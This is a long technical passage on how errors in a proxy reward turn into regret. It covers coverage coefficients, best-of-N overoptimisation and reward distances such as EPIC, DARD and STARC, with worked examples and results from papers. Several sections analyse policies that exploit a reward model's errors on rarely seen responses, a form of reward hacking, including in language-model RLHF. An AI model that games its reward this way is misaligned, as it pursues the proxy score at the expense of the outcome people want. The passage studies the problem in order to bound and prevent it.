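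A stronger assumption about the form of the reward can replace exhaustive measurement. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how much of a patch of ground is road or trees. An expert scores whole runs, and a regression finds the weights. If the expert's scores are off by at most δ and the regression fits those scores to within ε, the optimal policy for the learned reward loses at most 2(δ + ε). The bound has no horizon factor because δ and ε are errors in the score of a whole run, not of a single step.

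The result requires the average feature totals of both the learned policy and the truly optimal policy to be weighted averages of the totals in the scored runs. One can check this for the learned policy after training, but checking it for the optimal policy requires knowing the true reward, unless the scored runs are varied enough to cover every policy.

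## Why does a small average error on the data not guarantee small regret?

A random sample is enough to estimate the average error, but that average can be low even when the error on a rare action is large. A policy trained on the proxy may choose that action every time.

In the three-action example, a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. The proxy that scores c at 1.1 and is otherwise exact has an optimal policy that always chooses c, so the policy's normalised regret is 1. If the data contain a and b with frequency 0.495 each and c with frequency 0.01, the proxy's average absolute error is only 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, about 1% of the range of the true reward.

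No threshold on the average error would prevent such a failure. If c made up only one in a million data points, the average error would be 0.0000011 and the regret would still be 1.

The regret depends heavily on which actions the error falls on. The mean squared error here is 0.01 × 1.1² = 0.0121. If all of it came from a, or all of it from b, the proxy would be off by about 0.16 on that action, which is too little to change which action it ranks highest. If it came equally from both, the proxy could rank b just above a, giving a normalised regret of 0.2. The same mean squared error can produce a normalised regret of 1 only if it falls on the rare action.

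### From average error to regret

A bound based on average error therefore has to include how well the data cover what a policy does. As before, π* is the best policy under the true reward, π̂ is the best policy under the proxy, and Ĵ is the return under the proxy. The regret of π̂ splits into three gaps:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle gap is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Any regret therefore comes from the proxy's errors in the returns of the best policy and the chosen policy. Let e(s, a) be the absolute difference between the proxy and the true reward. For a policy with occupancy measure μ, the error in its return is at most Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a) / (1−γ).

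This sum weights the errors by how often the policy visits each pair, but we only know about errors weighted by d(s, a), the frequency of each pair in the data. A change of measure gets from one to the other by multiplying and dividing by d:

Σ μ e = Σ d · (μ/d) · e

The right-hand side is an average over the data of a product, (μ/d) times e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the square root of the average of (μ/d)² times the average of e². The average of e² is the mean squared error, or MSE. The average of (μ/d)² over the data is Σ μ²/d, which is the same as the average of μ/d over what the policy visits. This is the policy's coverage coefficient, C(π). Hence

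regret ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · ( √(C(π*) · MSE) + √(C(π̂) · MSE) )

and dividing by the return range gives a bound on normalised regret.

A policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as it occurs in the data has a coverage coefficient of 1, the lowest possible value. If a policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, its coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee.

In the example, always choosing c has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.01 = 100. Multiplying this by the mean squared error gives 1.21, and the square root is 1.1, exactly the proxy's error on c. Always choosing a has a coefficient of about 2.02, so the same calculation gives 0.16, although the proxy makes no error on a. With γ = 0.9, adding the two values gives a bound on raw regret of about 12.6. The return range is 10, so the bound on normalised regret is 1.26, which correctly guarantees nothing, since normalised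 regret cannot exceed 1. The bound would rule out a normalised regret of 1 with these data only if the mean squared error were below about 0.0077.

A simpler version of the argument multiplies the average absolute error by the largest value of μ/d. For the policy that always chooses c, this again gives 100 × 0.011 = 1.1. When a policy spreads its probability over many actions, the largest ratio can be far greater than the average, and this difference matters for best-of-N sampling.

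### Covering one policy or covering all of them

The coefficient C(π*) concerns only the best policy. The easiest way to keep it small is to collect data from someone who already acts well, since data from the best policy itself give a coefficient of 1, as *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The coefficient C(π̂) concerns whichever policy the optimisation produces, which nobody knows in advance. A guarantee made before training must therefore allow for the worst-covered policy. In the example, C(π*) is about 2, but the largest coefficient of any policy is 100.

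Much of the theory of coverage comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. Covering every policy requires a highly exploratory dataset, according to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so recent work aims to require coverage of only the best policy. Some papers define coverage by the largest ratio, while others, such as *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), use an average like the one above.

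A learner that simply maximises its estimate of the reward can have large regret even when the data cover the best policy well. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show this with a bandit problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose that 455 of 500 data points come from the best action, which gives it an excellent coverage coefficient of 1.1, and the other 45 come from 45 different actions. Almost certainly, at least one of those 45 actions gave a reward of 1 on its only trial. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will then choose one of these, whose true average reward is 0.25. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset of 500 points or more, there is a problem with rewards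 between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of at most 1.1 in which this rule loses nearly 0.3 on average.

These errors arise by chance, and picking the maximum tends to select the largest overestimates. If the proxy is off by x or more on some set of actions, that set can make up at most MSE/x² of the data, where MSE is the mean squared error. With an MSE of 0.0121, errors of 1.1 or more can affect at most 1% of the data. Any large errors are therefore on actions that are rare in the data, and if some of them are overestimates, a policy can raise its proxy return by taking those actions more often.

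The table shows the three-action example as the policy moves probability to c and splits the rest equally between a and b.

| Probability of c | Coverage coefficient | Proxy's average error on what the policy does | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (as in the data) | 1 | 0.011 | 9.02 | 8.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.55 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 | 0 |

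The proxy stays the same, but its average error grows a hundredfold because the policy's actions are no longer distributed as they were in the data. This is called distribution shift. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same risk for language models, where a policy that maximises a learned reward may drift too far from its initial model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes fitting the reward model with more weight on data that resemble the current policy's behaviour. But reweighting cannot supply information about responses that are missing from the data.

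### Coverage in large problems

The data frequencies add up to 1, so with K state-action pairs, the rarest has a frequency of at most 1/K. In a problem with one state, a policy that always takes the rarest action therefore has a coverage coefficient of at least K. Sampling all actions equally often minimises the coefficient of the worst-covered policy, and gives every policy that always takes the same action a coefficient of exactly K. If the true rewards span a range of 1, guaranteeing a normalised regret below 0.2 then requires a mean squared error below 0.01/K, which is 0.0033 for three actions and 0.00001 for a thousand.

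Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the worst coefficient is never more than 1 divided by the smallest data frequency. With more than one state it may be lower, because a policy usually can't spend all its time on one state-action pair.

A high correlation does not guarantee small regret either. Viola examines how much one can lose by picking the highest-scoring candidate on each task, given only the correlation between scores and real outcomes. At a correlation of 0.9, the worst case is a total loss with fifteen or more candidates.

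For a language model, the coverage coefficient can be very large. There are roughly 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less under the base policy. A policy that always gave that response would have a coverage coefficient of at least 10^470. Even a fairly natural response can have poor coverage. If the base policy gives each of its 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000027, and a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of about 38,000.

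Covering a good policy can still be easy, because many different responses may be equally good. Suppose the base policy answers a maths question correctly one time in five. A policy that gives only those correct answers, in the same relative proportions, produces each of them five times as often, so its coverage coefficient is only 5. It therefore matters a lot whether a guarantee requires coverage of one good policy or of every policy.

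Neither can be determined from the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy's coverage depends on which policy is best, and that is what the learner is trying to find out.

### A limit for every selection rule

The bound above applies to a learner that simply maximises the proxy. A more careful learner could avoid badly covered actions, but there is a limit to how much this can help. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm that receives a prompt, draws responses from a base policy, obtains each response's proxy score and its probability under the base policy, and returns one response. They measure the proxy's mean squared error on responses from the base policy, and regret against a comparator, which can be any policy with a high true reward. There is only one step, so the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears.

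For any such algorithm, and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest coefficient of any policy, they prove that there are a true reward, a proxy with the given mean squared error and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · MSE)

More computation doesn't help, because the limit comes from missing information about the true reward. If the base policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, C can be as high as 100. A mean squared error of 0.0121 then gives a limit of 0.275 per choice.

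A simple case shows why some such limit must exist. Suppose the proxy scores all three actions at 0, and the true reward is 0 for a and b but either −1.1 or +1.1 for c. The mean squared error is 0.0121 either way, and the proxy is identical, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. If it chooses c with probability q, it loses 1.1q in the first case and 1.1(1−q) in the second, so it loses at least 0.55 in one of them.

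The general proof also sets the proxy to zero everywhere, which fixes how often the algorithm gives each response. It then makes the true reward high where the comparator gives a response more often than the algorithm does, and low where it gives it less often, with larger values on responses that are rare under the base policy. If the algorithm's policy is far from the base policy, the comparator is the base policy, and the algorithm gives responses with low true reward too often. If the algorithm's policy is close to the base policy, the comparator is a mixture of the base policy and the worst-covered policy, and the algorithm gives responses with high true reward too rarely.

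Some true rewards in this proof are negative, although the paper otherwise assumes rewards between 0 and a maximum. Adding the same constant to the proxy and the true reward fixes this without changing the error or the regret, if the errors are small enough to fit in the allowed range.

The limit depends on how well the data covers the comparator policy, not the chosen one, so a careful algorithm can keep its regret from depending on the worst-covered policy. Pessimistic algorithms, which are reluctant to choose high-scoring responses that were rarely sampled, come within a constant factor of the limit, which is why Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) call it tight in *Privacy Without Regret*.

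### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In the three-action example, it returns c if any sample is c, b if every sample is b, and a otherwise.

| N | Chance that c is among the samples | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

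A few samples help because they make it likely that a is available. After that, each extra sample mostly adds another chance to draw c.

Huang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √(N · MSE)

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and N is larger than C by at least a logarithmic factor. The term C/N covers the risk that the samples include nothing as good as the comparator's responses. To derive it, the proof imagines someone who knows the comparator and tries to imitate it by accepting or rejecting the same N samples. Best-of-N always picks a response with at least as high a proxy score as the imitator's, and the imitation improves as N grows.

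The term √(N · MSE) bounds the proxy's error on the response that best-of-N returns. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples, so it returns any given response at most N times as often as the base policy does. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, so the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives the bound. Choosing a small N is a crude way to stay close to the data.

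If C = 10 and the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.0001, both terms of best-of-N's regret bound are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the term for the risk of missing good responses falls to 0.001, but the error term rises to 1, the largest possible regret. With the best choice of N, the bound is on the order of the cube root of C · MSE, here 0.1, whereas the limit for all algorithms is on the order of the square root, here about 0.03. Cutting the MSE by a factor of a million lowers the limit by a factor of 1,000, but lowers best-of-N's bound by a factor of only 100.

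Huang and colleagues construct a problem with three responses to show that the growth with N is real. The table gives the numbers for N = 100, a mean squared error of 0.0025 and C = 10.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.895 | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |

The overrated response has a base probability of 1/(2N), so it is among the N samples about 39% of the time. Best-of-N then always returns it and loses 0.5 in true reward, for an expected loss of about 0.2. With N = 100, the error of 0.5 on this response adds only 0.00125 to the mean squared error. With N = 400, making the response four times rarer and lowering its true reward to 0 doubles the expected loss but adds the same amount to the mean squared error.

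This construction uses a different problem for each N. If the problem stays fixed while N grows, the regret levels off, as it does in the three-action example. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) likewise finds that in its worst case the regret of best-of-N tends to a constant above zero. One could stop increasing N where the decline starts, but Huang and colleagues note that this point may be impossible to know in practice, especially since it can differ from prompt to prompt.

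A more elaborate construction shows that best-of-N can't in general beat the cube root, however N is chosen. In an endless list of responses, the base policy makes each response a quarter as likely as the one before, while the comparator makes each half as likely, up to some point in the list. The ratio of the comparator's probability to the base policy's therefore doubles with each response up to that point, but the comparator seldom gives the responses with the highest ratios. If the doubling stops after 20 responses, the average ratio is about 7.7 and the largest is over a million. No algorithm can reproduce the comparator's rarer responses from few samples, and when there are many samples, best-of-N picks responses that the proxy overrates.

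If the largest ratio is also small, best-of-N does much better. With N slightly above that ratio, its regret is of the order of the square root of the product of the largest ratio and the mean squared error, up to a logarithmic factor. This covers tasks where answers are either right or wrong, because the policy that gives only correct answers, in the base policy's proportions, has the same ratio for every correct answer.

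Coverage would matter even with a perfect proxy, because best-of-N can't return a response that the base policy never generates. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a guarantee for an exact reward between 0 and 1. If 5% of the comparator's responses are ones it gives more than 50 times as often as the base policy does, about 460 samples are enough to keep the regret below 0.06. The paper also proves that a condition of this kind is necessary.

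### Do trained networks make the worst possible errors?

A lower bound of this kind shows that no better guarantee can follow from coverage and mean squared error alone. It doesn't show that any actual reward model makes the kind of errors the proof requires. Huang and colleagues say that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

A proxy with a higher mean squared error can even cause less regret. In the three-action example, a proxy that gives exactly half the true reward (0.5, 0.4 and 0) has a mean squared error of about 0.2 on the data, about 17 times as high as that of the proxy that overrates c. Yet optimising the halved reward causes no regret.

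Random errors also cause much less regret than the worst case. Viola adds Gaussian noise of size σ to the scores of competing robot policies and other systems, and finds that the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as σ², whereas the worst-case guarantee from the correlation shrinks only in proportion to σ. Noise is likely to reverse two options only if their scores are within about σ of each other. As σ falls, such close pairs become rarer and reversing them causes less regret. On nine published tables of results, reducing σ from 0.08 to 0.01 raised the ratio of the worst-case guarantee to the actual regret from 31 to 180.

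The difference is just as large for best-of-N. If the errors are Gaussian and independent of the true reward, the largest of N errors is only about √(2 ln N) times their typical size. For N = 8,192, this factor is 4.2, while the worst-case factor, √N, is about 90. With independent Gaussian errors, more samples never reduce the expected true reward. A very high score still requires a large positive error, but a response with a higher true reward can reach that score with a smaller error, and this advantage grows with the score.

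Huang and colleagues' experiments fall between these extremes. They used N = 8,192 with the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At that N, a root mean squared error of 0.012 is enough to make the error term exceed 1. Yet best-of-N improved accuracy over the base model by 4%, 12% and 13% with three of the four reward models. With the smallest reward model, it reduced accuracy by about 6%. GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, and according to the theory, best-of-N should do well in that case if N is well chosen.

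The favourable assumption about errors may be wrong for a particular network. In the bandit problem of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the errors were purely random, but the learner still failed because they were much larger on actions with little data. A reward model that is less reliable on unusual responses has the same weakness.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead dispute the choice of measures. People usually train reward models on comparisons between two responses, so the paper measures a proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two responses from the base policy is better. It measures success by win rate, which is how often a policy's response beats one from the base policy. If this pairwise error is small and N is well chosen, best-of-N is optimal. Sriraman and Block therefore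 attribute best-of-N's worse performance in Huang and colleagues' analysis to that analysis's assumptions.

Too large an N is still harmful under these measures. In the three-action example, the proxy disagrees with the true reward on just under 2% of pairs, but with 500 samples best-of-N almost always returns c, which never beats another action. The result doesn't carry over to normalised regret, because Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small regret in expected reward. A comparison records which response is better but not by how much. For instance, a policy that earns 0.905 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest wins 99% of comparisons with one that always earns 0.9, although its average reward is lower, at 0.896.

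## Which distance between reward functions controls regret?

A good distance between a proxy and the true reward is small when the proxy is safe to optimise and large when it isn't. Distances that compare rewards number by number, such as L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), don't achieve this. In the three-action example, where a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, a proxy that doubles every reward causes no regret but has an L2 distance of 1.28 from the true reward. The proxy that changes only c's reward, to 1.1, is closer, at 1.1, but its best policy has a normalised regret of 1.

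*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* discusses two ways to ignore changes that preserve the ranking of policies, such as doubling the reward. The first takes the smallest distance between any function that ranks policies like the proxy and any function that ranks them like the true reward. This is always 0, because scaling both functions down shrinks any distance between them. The second fixes the scale of one function and searches numerically for the nearest equivalent of the other. On a simple task this took 31 hours, while the paper's own distance, EPIC, took less than two.

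EPIC and its successors DARD and STARC avoid the search. Each removes potential shaping from both rewards, rescales what remains, and measures the difference. All three are pseudometrics, so they are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, but two different reward functions can be at distance 0.

### EPIC

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. To remove shaping, it replaces the reward for going from s to s′ with

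R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ m(s′) − γ M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly chosen actions and next states, and M is the average of m(s) over all states. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving a high-potential state, which lowers m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the effect. Adding γ m(s′) cancels the effect for the state the robot enters, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

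Suppose the original reward is zero everywhere, and shaping gives the corridor a potential of 1 and the charger a potential of 2. With γ = 0.9, driving to the charger earns 0.8, staying in the corridor −0.1, staying at the charger −0.2 and driving back −1.1. The average reward is 0.35 for transitions that start in the corridor and −0.65 for those that start at the charger, and M is −0.15. For driving to the charger, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.35 − 0.585 + 0.135 = 0. It also gives 0 for the other three transitions.

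EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and takes √((1−ρ)/2) as the distance. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so no separate rescaling is needed. Perfectly correlated rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones 1.

In one test, a simulated object had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies that scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Policies from two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, scored −27 and −31. The distances also predicted which rewards would work in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

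The choice of transitions matters for the same reason that coverage mattered for average error. The paper includes a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. The policy trained on Mirage scored −30. But Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because neither often goes near that state. Mixing the two kinds of movement raised the distance to 0.40.

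EPIC ignores the environment's transition probabilities by design. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but a learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Optimising the learned reward still leads to the best option as long as A is reachable. In an environment without A, it leads to C, the worst option. EPIC can detect such errors before the environment changes, but only by evaluating rewards for transitions that may be impossible.

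### DARD

A learned reward is unreliable on impossible transitions, because nothing like them appears in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such transitions can outnumber the possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) counts at least 10,000 conceivable transitions on a 10 × 10 grid, but a robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

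DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, keeps the structure of EPIC's formula but draws next states from a model of the environment. The average reward for leaving a state then covers only states the agent can reach from there. The last term pairs a state reachable from s with a state reachable from s′, so it can still include impossible transitions, though usually less extreme ones. As in EPIC, the distance is computed from the correlation between the two transformed rewards.

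Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. A reward model fitted directly to reward labels was at an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, but a DARD distance of only 0.03. The policy trained on this model scored 12.0 and the one trained on the true reward scored 9.6, so DARD was the better predictor. In a second task, with a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to labels when measured by EPIC (0.165 against 0.182), but slightly farther when measured by DARD (0.064 against 0.050). The policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored 33 and the other scored 82, so only the DARD ranking was correct.

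Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as happens with robots that move in very small time steps. They also prove no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD's method of removing shaping may change the ranking of policies, and that impossible transitions can still affect the distance. In their example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the policy does, and two reward functions differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under both reward functions, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

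### Computing a STARC distance

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance first applies a linear function to both rewards to remove potential shaping and redistribution over next states. It then divides each nonzero result by its size under some norm and measures the difference between the two rescaled rewards. EPIC and DARD don't fully remove redistribution, so they can assign a positive distance to two rewards that give every policy the same return.

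Skalse and colleagues offer a practical choice for the first step, which they call Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. It starts from any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Let V(s) be the return that this policy expects from state s. VAL replaces the reward for action a in state s with

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] − V(s)

where the average is over the next states that a can lead to. The result is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow it from the start. Averaging removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by the potential of s, which cancels the terms that shaping added to the reward.

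In the three-action example, the random policy has a return of 6. VAL turns the reward of a into 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 0.4, that of b into 0.2 and that of c into −0.6. Dividing these by their L2 norm, 0.75, gives 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. For the proxy with rewards 0.9, 1 and 0, the same steps give 0.34, 0.47 and −0.81. The L2 distance between the two results is 0.28. Skalse halves the L2 distance to get a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, which here is 0.14.

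(The standard version removes shaping and redistribution by choosing the equivalent reward function with the smallest L2 norm. This is usually too expensive to compute, but in this example it gives the same result as VAL. So does EPIC, if it weights the three actions equally, because with only one state there are no impossible transitions.)

The table gives this distance for several proxies. The last column shows the largest normalised loss from replacing one policy with another whose proxy return is at least as high.

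| Proxy rewards for a, b, c | STARC distance | Normalised regret of the proxy's best policy | Largest normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −0.8, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss of 0.28 in the second row comes from replacing "always a" with a policy that chooses b with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1. Both have a proxy return of 9, but the true return falls from 10 to 7.2. In the third row, the proxy's best policy is also optimal under the true reward. But replacing "always b" with a policy that chooses a with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.9 lowers the true return from 8 to 1 without changing the proxy return.

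### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues use the quantity in the last column to define what a distance should do. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for every true reward R, every proxy R̂, and any two policies where π₂ has at least as high a proxy return as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · d(R, R̂) · return range

If π₁ is optimal under the true reward and π₂ is optimal under the proxy, the left-hand side is the regret, so U · d is an upper bound on normalised regret. The definition also covers training that stops early or starts from a poor policy, as long as the proxy return doesn't fall.

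A distance is complete if the reverse also holds. For some positive constant L and any two reward functions, there must be a pair of policies where π₂ has at least as high a proxy return and yet

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · d(R, R̂) · return range

The distance between two trivial rewards, under which all policies are equally good, must also be 0. A small sound distance guarantees that no such switch loses much, while a large complete distance guarantees that at least one does.

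Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. The proof of soundness first applies the argument used for uniform error to the rescaled rewards. If they are close, switching policies without lowering the return under one can't lower the return under the other by much. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this loss by the size of the true reward after shaping and redistribution are removed. Among the rewards that remain after this removal, only the zero reward has a return range of 0, so the return range is a norm on them. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the size of the true reward after the removal is at most a constant times its return range.

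In the second row of the table, the rescaled rewards are 0.28 apart and the rescaled true reward has a range of 1.34. The action probabilities of any two policies are at most √2 apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the normalised loss is at most 0.28 × √2/1.34, or about 0.30. The actual worst case is 0.28.

The proof of completeness is geometric. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid that contains a small ball. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the policies in the ball that share a given proxy return lie on a flat slice. If the proxy and the true reward rank policies differently, the true return usually varies along this slice. The proof compares two policies at opposite ends of the slice through the ball's centre, along the direction where the true return changes fastest. Their proxy returns are equal, but their true returns differ by an amount proportional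 to the ball's diameter and at least proportional to the distance between the two rewards. The switch from "always a" in the example is also a move between policies with equal proxy returns. If the two rewards are nearly opposite, raising the proxy return directly lowers the true return more than moving along the slice does.

All sound and complete distances therefore agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, the worst normalised loss is at least L₁ · d₁ and at most U₂ · d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping their roles gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve much on STARC. In practice, though, the constant factors can be large.

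### Why EPIC's bound on regret is not enough

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the regret of the proxy's optimal policy is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1−γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward under the L2 norm. K is the largest ratio, at any time step, between how often either reward's optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition occurs in the chosen distribution. The bound holds whatever the transition probabilities are, but K can be enormous. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 even if the distribution covers all transitions equally. With γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying the reward's size and the distance is then about 1.3 million.

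Even with perfect coverage, the bound may not constrain normalised regret, because ‖R‖ can be far larger than the return range. For example, the robot in the lift controls only its lamp, and the true reward gives 0.01 per step for keeping the lamp off, plus 1000 or −1000 depending on the floor. If a proxy instead gives the 0.01 for keeping the lamp on, the best policy under the proxy has a normalised regret of 1.

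After EPIC removes shaping, both functions consist of 900 or −900, depending on where the lift is going, plus or minus 0.005 for the lamp. The floor rewards almost entirely determine the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.000006. This is consistent with the regret bound, because the robot can lose only 0.1 and the bound is about 0.9 when ‖R‖ is about 1000 and K is 1, its smallest possible value. VAL removes the floor rewards entirely, because the robot can't influence them. This leaves only the lamp rewards, so the STARC distance is 1.

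Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any transition probabilities, so EPIC is never sound. They take a reward and its negative, shrink both, and add a large amount of redistribution to each. The two rewards then look almost identical, but each still ranks policies as it did before.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose a reward function rewards only one action in one state, giving 1 if the action leads to one next state and 0.1 if it leads to another. The EPIC distance between this function and the version with the two values swapped is positive. In every environment, though, either both versions reward that action or both are trivial, so they rank policies the same way.

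More generally, no distance that ignores transition probabilities can be both sound and complete. Two rewards that depend only on the state may rank policies differently if the robot can choose where to go, but both rank all policies as equal if the next state is random whatever the robot does. The distance between them must be positive to be sound in the first environment and 0 to be complete in the second, so it can't be the same in both. Choosing between EPIC and STARC therefore partly means choosing between a weaker guarantee for every environment and a stronger one for a single known environment.

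### How well do the distances predict regret?

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, most of which combined a way to remove shaping, a norm for rescaling the rewards and a norm for measuring the distance between them. They generated random decision processes with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Two unrelated random rewards are almost always far apart, so the pairs included intermediate rewards on the line from one reward to another. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward, computed its normalised regret under the other reward, and averaged the two regrets.

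The table shows how well several distances correlated with this regret, all using the L2 norm.

| Steps before measuring | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Rescaling only | 0.618 |
| Removing shaping as in EPIC, then rescaling | 0.778 |
| Removing shaping as in DARD, then rescaling | 0.782 |
| VAL, then rescaling (a STARC distance) | 0.856 |

Rescaling is essential, because VAL without it had a correlation of only 0.146. Replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm, which sums absolute values, raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. VAL did better than EPIC's method in 40 of 42 combinations when both used the same norms.

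The choice of norm mattered almost as much. The correlations of STARC distances ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, although all these distances are equal up to constant factors. DARD's method reached 0.861 with an L1 norm that weighted each transition by its probability, slightly better than STARC with the L2 norm. The best result, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping, also with a weighted norm. In these random processes, an action could typically lead to about five of the 32 states, but the researchers also drew random rewards for the impossible moves to the other 27. Part of STARC's advantage over the original EPIC therefore comes from leaving out transitions that never happen.

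The experiment also considered only optimal policies, whereas the soundness and completeness bounds in the theorems concern the worst pair of policies.

In larger environments, the distances are hard to estimate. Skalse and colleagues used a neural network to approximate VAL in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. Without the halving, distances here run from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
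|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the first estimate is too high because errors in either direction add to the measured difference. The estimates can still rank candidate rewards, but an error of 0.9 makes them useless in a regret bound.

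### Using the distances

Converting a STARC distance into a bound on regret requires the constant U, which depends on the environment. Suppose a robot sorts parcels that arrive at random, and one in a thousand is fragile. Sorting an ordinary parcel correctly earns 0.01, sorting a fragile one correctly earns 1, and mistakes earn 0. A proxy gives the true rewards for fragile parcels but rewards the wrong choice for ordinary ones. The STARC distance, computed with VAL and half the L2 distance, is 0.01, because the norm weights both kinds of parcel equally and the fragile ones have much larger rewards. But nearly all parcels are ordinary, so the policy that is optimal under the proxy has a normalised regret of 0.91. U must therefore be at least 91 in this environment, compared with about 2 for the three-action example, and it would be larger if fragile parcels were rarer.

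Any such comparison also requires the true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends these distances for datasets that include true rewards, where they remove the need to train a policy. If the true reward is hard to evaluate, a benchmark's designers can carefully build one stand-in within a known distance of it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any other reward to the true one is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus that known distance.

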